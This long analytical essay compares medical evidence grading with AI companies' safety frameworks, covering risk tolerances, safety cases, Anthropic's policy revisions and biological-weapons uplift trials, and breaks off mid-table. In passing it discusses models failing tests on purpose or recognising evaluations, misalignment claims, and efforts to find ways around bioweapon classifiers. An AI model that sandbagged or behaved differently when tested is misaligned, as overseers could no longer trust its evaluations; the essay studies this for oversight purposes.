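A drug company generally has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it gains little from a lack of studies. An AI company can usually release a model unless somebody has a reason to stop it. If regulators treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, developers can keep selling, and those that test least gain most. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, while many of the harms fall on people outside the company. Users may also gain from an earlier release if the model turns out to be safe.

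The developer also holds much of the missing evidence. It knows what data it used, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent about their models' effects on society. Outside testers with little time or access can easily miss a problem, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

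People who sue over AI systems face the same difficulty. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that their claims often fail before trial. They need evidence to get access to a company's records, but the evidence is in those records.

### What businesses cite to regulators

US agencies have to consider public comments before they issue a rule, so companies can put their evidence on the record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what commenters cite. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI dockets (proposed rules and requests for information). After removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments, which appear to come from only 26 of the dockets.

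A language model extracted the citations. In 101 comments that the researchers had annotated by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, then compared commenters, controlling for comment length. The table gives the number of citations relative to a business comment of the same length.

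| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, although 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations. About 42 percent of the research citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

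Tran and colleagues examined the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, and found little sign of it in the comments. They think businesses' sparse citations conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, but the data do not quite show this, because the study groups all businesses together and does not record which of them asked for more evidence or opposed a rule. It also counts sources without assessing their quality, so a cited website may be a detailed technical report or a press release. Still, a regulator who relied on what businesses cited would see few research papers. Guideline developers avoid this problem by searching for the studies themselves.

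### Grading evidence without waiting for it

Casper and colleagues make a strong case against requiring a certain evidence grade before acting. If a company or government required high certainty before imposing any safeguard, it could almost never act in time on an unprecedented risk.

A certainty rating describes how much is known, but deciding what to do also depends on what is at stake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors decide how much evidence to require based on how severe and reversible an error would be, and what the alternatives are. They should not average everything into one score, since strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another. If several explanations remain possible, they should ask whether the same action would be justified under all of them. For example, a company may be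 unable to tell whether its model would help a novice make a weapon. Protecting the model weights from theft might be worthwhile either way, but blocking most questions about virology would be hard to justify if the model gave no real help. GRADE also allows some strong recommendations based on weak evidence.

Ratings could also make it harder to present a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, because they apply to reassuring claims too. If a company said that its model gave novices no meaningful help, but had run only a few small tests, a panel would have low certainty in that claim. In the 1950s, a public rating of the studies on smoking might have made it harder for tobacco companies to present its harms as an open question. It would not have revealed the companies' internal research, so ratings also need disclosure rules.

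Part of the criticism does apply to grading. A panel can rate only the studies it has, so its ratings inherit the biases that Casper and colleagues describe. A safety framework might end up with careful ratings for harms that are easy to measure and nothing on the rest. To prevent this, its writers would have to list the important outcomes before looking for studies, and report where they found none. Readers might also mistake "low certainty" for "low risk", and a lobbyist could encourage the mistake.

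### Early rules that are hard to remove

Critics of early regulation reply that a bad rule can remain in force after people know better. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links calls for restraint to the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The danger is greater in AI, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms have most of the resources. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may give those firms lasting control over the rules.

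The history of tobacco regulation also supports this reply, because an early rule helped the industry it was supposed to restrain. Cigarette companies lobbied for the mild warning of 1966 and resisted stronger ones, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal rules then overrode states' attempts to go further.

Failing to act can be just as hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988, a student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The underlying weaknesses remained when the network became commercial, and by then they were much harder to fix.

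Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A fixed training threshold may therefore miss some dangerous models. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are crude but defend them for registration, because a mistake usually leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. That defense doesn't address the dangerous models that fall below the threshold, which the government would learn nothing about. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan from the start to revise thresholds and, if necessary, replace training compute with another measure. Medical guidelines have a similar rule on updating, although the European heart failure guideline shows that a revision can still come late.

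## The case for engineering methods and developers' judgement

Some researchers who want better safety frameworks would rather borrow from aviation and nuclear power than from medicine. Those industries have decades of practice in preventing rare disasters. Others, including Anthropic, argue that developers cannot yet set detailed rules in advance and need room to revise them as they learn.

### A limit on acceptable risk

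SaferAI, an organisation that also scores companies' safety frameworks, has developed a detailed version of the engineering view. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare the companies' policies with standard practice in risk management and find large gaps. Companies do not state how much risk they accept, quantify risks or search for them systematically. Campos and colleagues worry most about the lack of a limit on acceptable risk, because without one the risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall further behind.

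Aviation has such a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues call this kind of limit a risk tolerance. Ideally it combines a probability with an amount of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain economic loss. If nobody can quantify the harm, a developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a chance of at most 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

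The example only illustrates the format, but it shows why a number is useful. If the risk stayed at 10 percent every year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65 percent. Readers can object to that figure much more easily than to a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from the limits in other industries. They argue that developers' choice of safeguards already implies a tolerance, but that outsiders cannot tell what it is.

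### From the limit to a test score

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into things a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they stop. If the model scores above a certain level on a risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a certain level on the control indicator paired with it. A developer whose safeguards fall short has to halt development until they improve.

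How effective safeguards must be depends on the model's capability and the risk tolerance. Suppose a model with a certain score would enable 20 serious attacks a year without safeguards, and the tolerance is one a year. The safeguards then have to stop 95 percent of the attacks. If a stronger model would enable 100 attacks a year, they have to stop 99 percent. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and often have to take their effectiveness as given. In practice, a developer can mainly vary how capable a model it builds.

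A risk model links a test score to real harm by splitting the path to a disaster into steps and estimating each one. Nuclear and aviation engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. For AI, one step might be a criminal group using a model to find a software flaw.

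Experts could estimate such steps in a Delphi survey. For example, they could decide which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test made of such tasks would have a clear real-world meaning, which ordinary benchmarks lack.

Developers can build the risk model and set the thresholds before the final training run. Afterwards they have to run the tests and look for dangers the risk model missed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model may help with biological weapons using knowledge it takes in during a conversation, even if it learned none of it in training.

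The numbers are the weak point of this scheme. Frontier AI has no long record of accidents to check them against, and differences between experts' guesses multiply along the path. If a path has four steps and experts put the chance of each step at 10 to 30 percent, the chance of the whole path could range from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 120. A developer might meet its tolerance or miss it by a wide margin, depending on whose guesses it used.

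Guideline methods could help with this. A systematic review could collect the studies on each step, and certainty ratings would show which estimates came from experiments and which from opinion. Campos and colleagues already want developers to record their methods and name the experts they consulted. A guideline body would also ask those experts to declare their interests.

The scheme leaves less room for weighing benefits against harms, as a guideline panel does. A panel may recommend a drug with serious side effects if it prevents enough deaths. A risk tolerance is a limit, so a model that exceeds it stays on hold however useful it is. Benefits can count when someone sets the limit, but not each time a new model reaches it.

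### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power also write safety cases, the structured arguments that OpenAI now presents as its ideal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own". Evidence is facts that readers can trust, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For instance, a developer might argue that a model which fails at simplified attacks would also fail at real ones. Large claims usually break down into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

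Writing the argument down gives critics something specific to challenge. They might accept the test results but doubt that the simplified attacks were easier, or suspect that the model had failed on purpose.

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence into seven overlapping families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. For example, test scores are empirical, studies of a model's internal workings are mechanistic, mathematical proofs are formal, and data from actual use are operational. Readers cannot judge how strong a piece of evidence is from its family alone, since people can run tests carefully or carelessly.

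Even supporters of safety cases accept that the older engineering practice does not fit AI well. Engineers of an aircraft control system work to a precise specification, and the same input gives the same output. Once they have checked the design, the safety case mostly remains valid until somebody changes the design. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no certified system to compare it with, so they argue that it is no worse than what people used before. If a firm builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the safety case with new test results, and government bodies or accredited outsiders to check it.

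Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its chapter on misalignment contains eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment which runs through all of a model's behaviour, and which Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support this one:

| Basis for the smaller claim | Anthropic's judgement of the danger |
|---|---|
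| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Alignment tests of the current models | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence is enough to support "very unlikely" on its own, so the conclusion depends on combining them. Independent lines of evidence can make a stronger case together, but these may share a weakness. If models can tell when they are being tested, the results may be misleading for both the earlier and current models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

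Phrases like "somewhat unlikely" express how probable the danger is. A GRADE-style rating would add how sure Anthropic is of that judgement, and why. For example, a panel might have low certainty in the evidence from earlier models because current models are more capable, and very low certainty in the alignment tests if models often recognise that they are being tested. Readers could then see which part of the argument most needs better evidence.

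### One system or many cases

A safety case would differ from a guideline even if it included ratings. A guideline recommends an action for many similar cases. WHO's panel could recommend corticosteroids for severe COVID-19 without knowing the individual patients, because researchers had tested the drugs on many people like them. A safety case is an argument that one system is acceptable in one setting, so a developer that gives the model new tools or releases it to different users may have to make the case again. A guideline can also be sound even though the treatment fails some patients, but a single failure of a frontier model might be the catastrophe that the safety case was supposed to rule out.

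Drug approval, which concerns a single product, is closer to a safety case than a clinical guideline is. Guideline panels later advise doctors on when to use the approved drugs.

AI companies need both kinds of document. A safety framework resembles a guideline in that it covers models that do not exist yet, while the decision to release a particular model calls for a safety case. The framework could set out what every safety case must contain and how strong its evidence must be. A panel could also review the evidence on a common safeguard, such as classifiers, across many models and companies. Each developer could then cite the review and add tests of its own system.

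Safety cases are harder to reconcile with the neutral starting point of a guideline. A guideline panel begins with an open question, whereas someone writing a safety case begins with the conclusion that the system is safe and has to support it, which makes it tempting to leave out awkward results. A systematic review would make leaving them out harder.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic found the thresholds in its first policy, written in 2023, much more ambiguous than it had expected. That is a problem for any scheme that relies on clear thresholds, whether the scheme comes from engineering or medicine. Anthropic had planned to use the thresholds to trigger its own safeguards, and to use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade other companies and governments to act. The plan partly worked. The policy pushed the company to build better classifiers for dangerous chemistry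 and biology, and in May 2025 the company activated a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it was too uncertain to make a strong case that the whole industry should act.

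Anthropic had already loosened its testing rules once, in October 2024. According to its change log, that version stopped relying on tests specified in advance because the best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The maximum time between full assessments rose from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because it did not think the science was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

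In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It asks instead for a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

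The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to settle a definition. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because the gains multiply. Anthropic changed the details in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement.

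Competition was another reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the level below that for models that can automate research. For its own security at this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects.

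Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one that the company completed in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders combined. Nobody could have enforced that goal, but it was specific enough for readers to tell whether the company claimed to have met it.

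### The dispute over the pause

Critics saw the rewrite as a retreat from a promise. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Two GovAI researchers reacted negatively at first, arguing that a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release anyway would have less effect. They also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken their own.

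The old promise had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a rival had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the promise was binding. GovAI's researchers report that Anthropic did not correct that impression, and that some people no longer trust its commitments.

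The two researchers nevertheless came to a more positive view, because they think an honest policy is better than promises a company will not keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind its competitors or use the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

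This last argument also applies to Campos and colleagues' scheme, which halts development when safeguards fall short. If a bad result would stop a company's work, its staff have a strong interest in finding a good one. Removing the consequence reduces that pressure, but so does having someone else judge the result. Anthropic has partly done the latter by setting rules for choosing outside reviewers, although its executives still make the final decision.

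Anthropic also had options between a promise to pause and non-binding goals. The GovAI researchers suggest commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

### The new policy in practice

The threshold for automated research soon became a test of the new approach. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more positive about the August report. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

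*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic's duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted report depends on a model crossing the threshold, and it is unclear whether a forecast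 triggers that duty.

Flexibility helped here by letting Anthropic act on a forecast before the full acceleration showed up in test results, but it also made the decision hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers could see the conclusion but little of the argument for it. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

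On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Amodei, still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants to slow it down, and proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI.

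The pause shows that a company may hold back models without a binding promise to do so. The GovAI researchers had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under the old policy. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

### Guideline methods in a flexible policy

Anthropic could adopt many guideline methods without giving up its flexibility, because they govern how people reach a decision and leave the result open. Certainty ratings would suit the zone of ambiguity particularly well. The company could report that the risk might be serious and that its certainty was low, instead of having to declare that a model had or had not crossed the biology threshold. Ratings could also give companies a shared way to judge how strong an argument is, which the present policy lacks.

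It would also help if developers gave the evidence for every important change. Anthropic's change log explains many revisions, but the GovAI researchers found no explanation in version 3.0 for removing radiological and nuclear risks, or references to cyber operations. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Cyber operations had never been a full category in Anthropic's policy, and there may have been good reasons to leave them out, but a guideline panel would have had to publish those reasons.

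The policy's industry-wide recommendations are the part that most resembles a guideline, since they address many developers and models. Guideline methods would fit them better than they fit Anthropic's plans for itself. A medical panel can recommend the best treatment even if some hospitals will not provide it, but Anthropic's plans also depend on what it can achieve while competing with other companies, which no review of the safety evidence can settle.

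Anthropic would probably resist a panel that could overrule its executives, at least until outside bodies judge all frontier developers the same way. It would also object to a fixed list of tests, but a systematic review does not need one, because reviewers could keep the same method even if every test in the studies changed.

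## Can evidence about AI risk be graded?

A company that wanted to publish certainty ratings would need rules for assigning them. The GRADE working group wrote its rules for health care, but raters can apply most of them to studies of AI. Raters have difficulty when nobody can study the outcome that matters, such as an attack with biological weapons.

### How GRADE works

The GRADE working group defines certainty as how sure one can be that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a range. Raters therefore have to choose a threshold or range. The best estimate of WHO's panel was that baricitinib prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients. The panel could be very sure that the drug prevents some deaths, but not that it prevents at least 20 per 1,000.

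Raters assign evidence one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and moderate certainty means they think it is probably close. Low certainty means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and very low certainty means it probably is.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, because random assignment tends to make the groups alike in everything except the treatment. Observational evidence starts with a low rating, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who do not in ways that affect their outcomes.

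Raters can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons. One is risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. Another is inconsistency, when studies of the same question give clearly different results. A third is imprecision, when the right decision depends on which end of the confidence interval is true, or when the studies recorded very few events.

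Indirectness is a gap between what researchers studied and what the decision is about. The patients, treatment or setting may differ, or the study may have measured a surrogate outcome. Before CAST, evidence that heart drugs suppressed extra beats was indirect evidence about their effect on deaths. The last reason for lowering a rating is publication bias. *What is GRADE?* (Siemieniuk and Guyatt, 2017), an introduction for the medical reference site BMJ Best Practice, calls it perhaps the most vexing because raters must make inferences about studies they have never seen. Hampton's lorcainide trial was one such study until it was published in 1993.

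Raters can also raise the rating, though they rarely do, for three reasons: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the remaining differences between the groups would make the effect look smaller, as when sicker patients received a drug and still did better than the others.

Each outcome has its own rating, so a panel that needs an overall rating usually takes the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision.

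Some estimates come from mathematical models instead of studies of patients. GRADE guidance from 2021 applies the same reasons for lowering certainty to these estimates, and raters judge both the model and its input data. For risk models in AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues similarly look for openly stated assumptions, calibration against real data, and tests of how much the results change when the assumptions change. Calibration is the hardest of these for catastrophic risks because there is almost no data on them.

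Siemieniuk and Guyatt accept that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently, but say that GRADE makes the reasoning transparent. They cite a 2013 study by Mustafa and colleagues that concluded the ratings are reproducible. That study concerned reviews of numerical results, so we can infer little from it about how well raters would agree on a mixture of AI tests, forecasts and incidents.

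The GRADE working group expects anyone who claims to have used GRADE to consider every reason for changing a rating, cover benefits as well as harms, and publish tables of the evidence. It also discourages modified versions, so an AI company that adapted the method would do better to give its version another name.

### The evidence companies use

Companies rely on several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is dangerous. Uplift trials are the closest to clinical trials, since researchers can randomly assign people to use a model or work without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory.

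Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are much more common. They test the model alone, so they measure help to a novice only indirectly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies could use such tests to help rule out risk as long as models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts on most of them, so the tests can no longer be used this way. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a project to examine how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability, much as CAST tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths.

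In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to get dangerous help out of a model. One success proves that the model can give such help, but Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it does not show how much novices in general would gain. Attack success rates are also hard to compare between models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which differences in these rates often came from how testers had measured success rather than from the quality of the attacks.

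Forecasts can fill gaps in the experimental evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial. Their forecast was that 12 percent of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone, and 27 percent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. GRADE sets no starting level for forecasts, but a record like this can help a panel judge how much to trust later ones.

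Incident reports concern real use. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Such cases show that the concern is not purely theoretical. But a company can report only what it detects, and five cases without a comparison group cannot show whether the model made a difference.

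### Standards for a single trial

Researchers have begun to write rules for uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles, four of which come from a standard textbook account of experimental validity. Most of them have a rough counterpart in GRADE, though the pairing here is illustrative:

| Principle for AI trials | What researchers should check | Nearest reason in GRADE |
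|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Whether the score measures the ability they care about | Indirectness |
| Internal validity | Whether access to AI caused the difference | Risk of bias |
| External validity | Which people, tasks and models the result applies to | Indirectness |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Whether the numbers can support the claim | Imprecision |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Whether others can see and repeat the work | Publication bias, in part |

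GRADE's inconsistency criterion has no counterpart among the principles, because they apply to a single trial and GRADE applies to all the trials of a question. Researchers could use the principles to plan a trial, and a panel could use GRADE to rate the evidence once several trials existed.

The guidelines also cover problems that drug trials seldom have. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a company may update its AI model halfway through. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which is now hard to avoid. The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

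Following every guideline can make a trial less realistic. Researchers are supposed to keep the model version fixed, but Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them. A real attacker would also switch to newer models. This makes their result more applicable to real conditions in mid-2025, though harder to attribute to a particular model.

### Evidence ladders for AI

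Other researchers have proposed ladders that rank evidence from weak to strong. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) proposes one with four rungs. The lowest rung is selected examples, which can show only that something is feasible. The highest is use by real people over time, which can support claims about usefulness and risk in that setting. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes seven rungs for scientific claims made with AI, from a possible mechanism to a finding that can support a drug or material. It compares its approach to evidence grading in medicine.

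Two other schemes resemble parts of GRADE. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, sorts studies by how directly they bear on the system in question, from direct evidence to background, which is close to GRADE's concept of indirectness. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) ranks ways of checking AI systems for bias and, like the trial principles, separates internal from external validity.

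*R-BED* (2026) is the most useful for safety frameworks because it grades safeguards. Its four levels are cumulative:

- **Present:** the safeguard exists and the developer has recorded it.
- **Designed:** someone has reviewed the design, including whether the model could get around the safeguard.
- **Observed:** tests show that it meets thresholds fixed in advance, even on a cautious reading of the results.
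- **Verified:** an independent party has checked that evidence.

A team that tests its own safeguard can reach "observed" at most. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the safeguard must reach at least "observed", and developers should aim for "verified".

The main difference from GRADE is that a ladder mostly assigns a level by the kind of evidence. GRADE raters also start with the kind of study, but then look for weaknesses, so a careless trial can end up at the bottom. The software ladder comes with a warning that a large benchmark may give a more precise comparison than a small real-world deployment, even though the deployment ranks higher. Ladders are quicker to use, and a developer can apply one to a single test, but they are less helpful for combining several studies that disagree.

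### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

Any grading method depends on access to the studies. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety, in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers usually publish the code and test set for an ordinary image recognition result. But when a developer reports that outside testers found its model gave no serious help with biological weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for its threshold.

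Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper and the materials that a reader would need to check it. How strong the claim may be would then depend on who can see those materials:

| Disclosure | Who can check the evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using the published prompts, code and scoring rules | An ordinary empirical claim |
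| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved independent auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The proposal covers conference papers, so it would not bind a company's own risk reports, but companies could still adopt the rule in their safety frameworks. It would affect biology most, since the paper's example of restricted evidence is a working test of weapons uplift. A company that refused to show such a test to any outsider could not use it to justify a release, which would give companies a good reason to let outsiders see these tests.

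GRADE raters face a similar difficulty, because they cannot judge a study's risk of bias without knowing how researchers ran it. But they have no separate rule for secret evidence, and medical panels seldom have to consider whether publishing a trial's methods would help someone kill many people.

### A worked example: safeguards against biological weapons

Suppose a panel asks whether misuse safeguards on a model prevent novices from getting serious help with biological weapons. The population is people with little training in biology. The intervention is a model with safeguards such as classifiers, and the comparison is the same model without them. The outcomes are how much help novices get and, ultimately, attacks.

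The answer depends on three conditions that must all hold. Access to an unprotected model must help novices, since otherwise the safeguards have nothing to prevent. The safeguards must remove that help, and removing it must make attacks rarer or less deadly.

Three large studies from 2026 bear on the first link. In the one reported by Hong and colleagues, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

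Few people in either group finished the core tasks. The AI group got further on average in most of the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied work on a computer instead. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

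Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 people write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some people used an unreleased Amazon model and others used only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10 percent of the scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve an earlier plan.

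| Study | Biology participants | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Finished the core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | Relative risk 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Correct answers on computer tasks | Over 17 percent | About 5 percent | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
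| Gupta and colleagues | 139 | Experts' scores for written plans | Not summarised in one figure | Not summarised in one figure | No material uplift |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot study. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared the company's Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. A reviewer could not combine this trial with the larger studies because it measured what Beam adds to an existing model rather than what AI adds to the internet.

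The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a panel. Each one describes how sure a panel could be about the effect of current models or safeguards on that outcome.

| | Laboratory tasks | Computer tasks | Written biological plans | Effect of safeguards on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High | High, if staff assigned people at random | Low: no group used the same model without safeguards |
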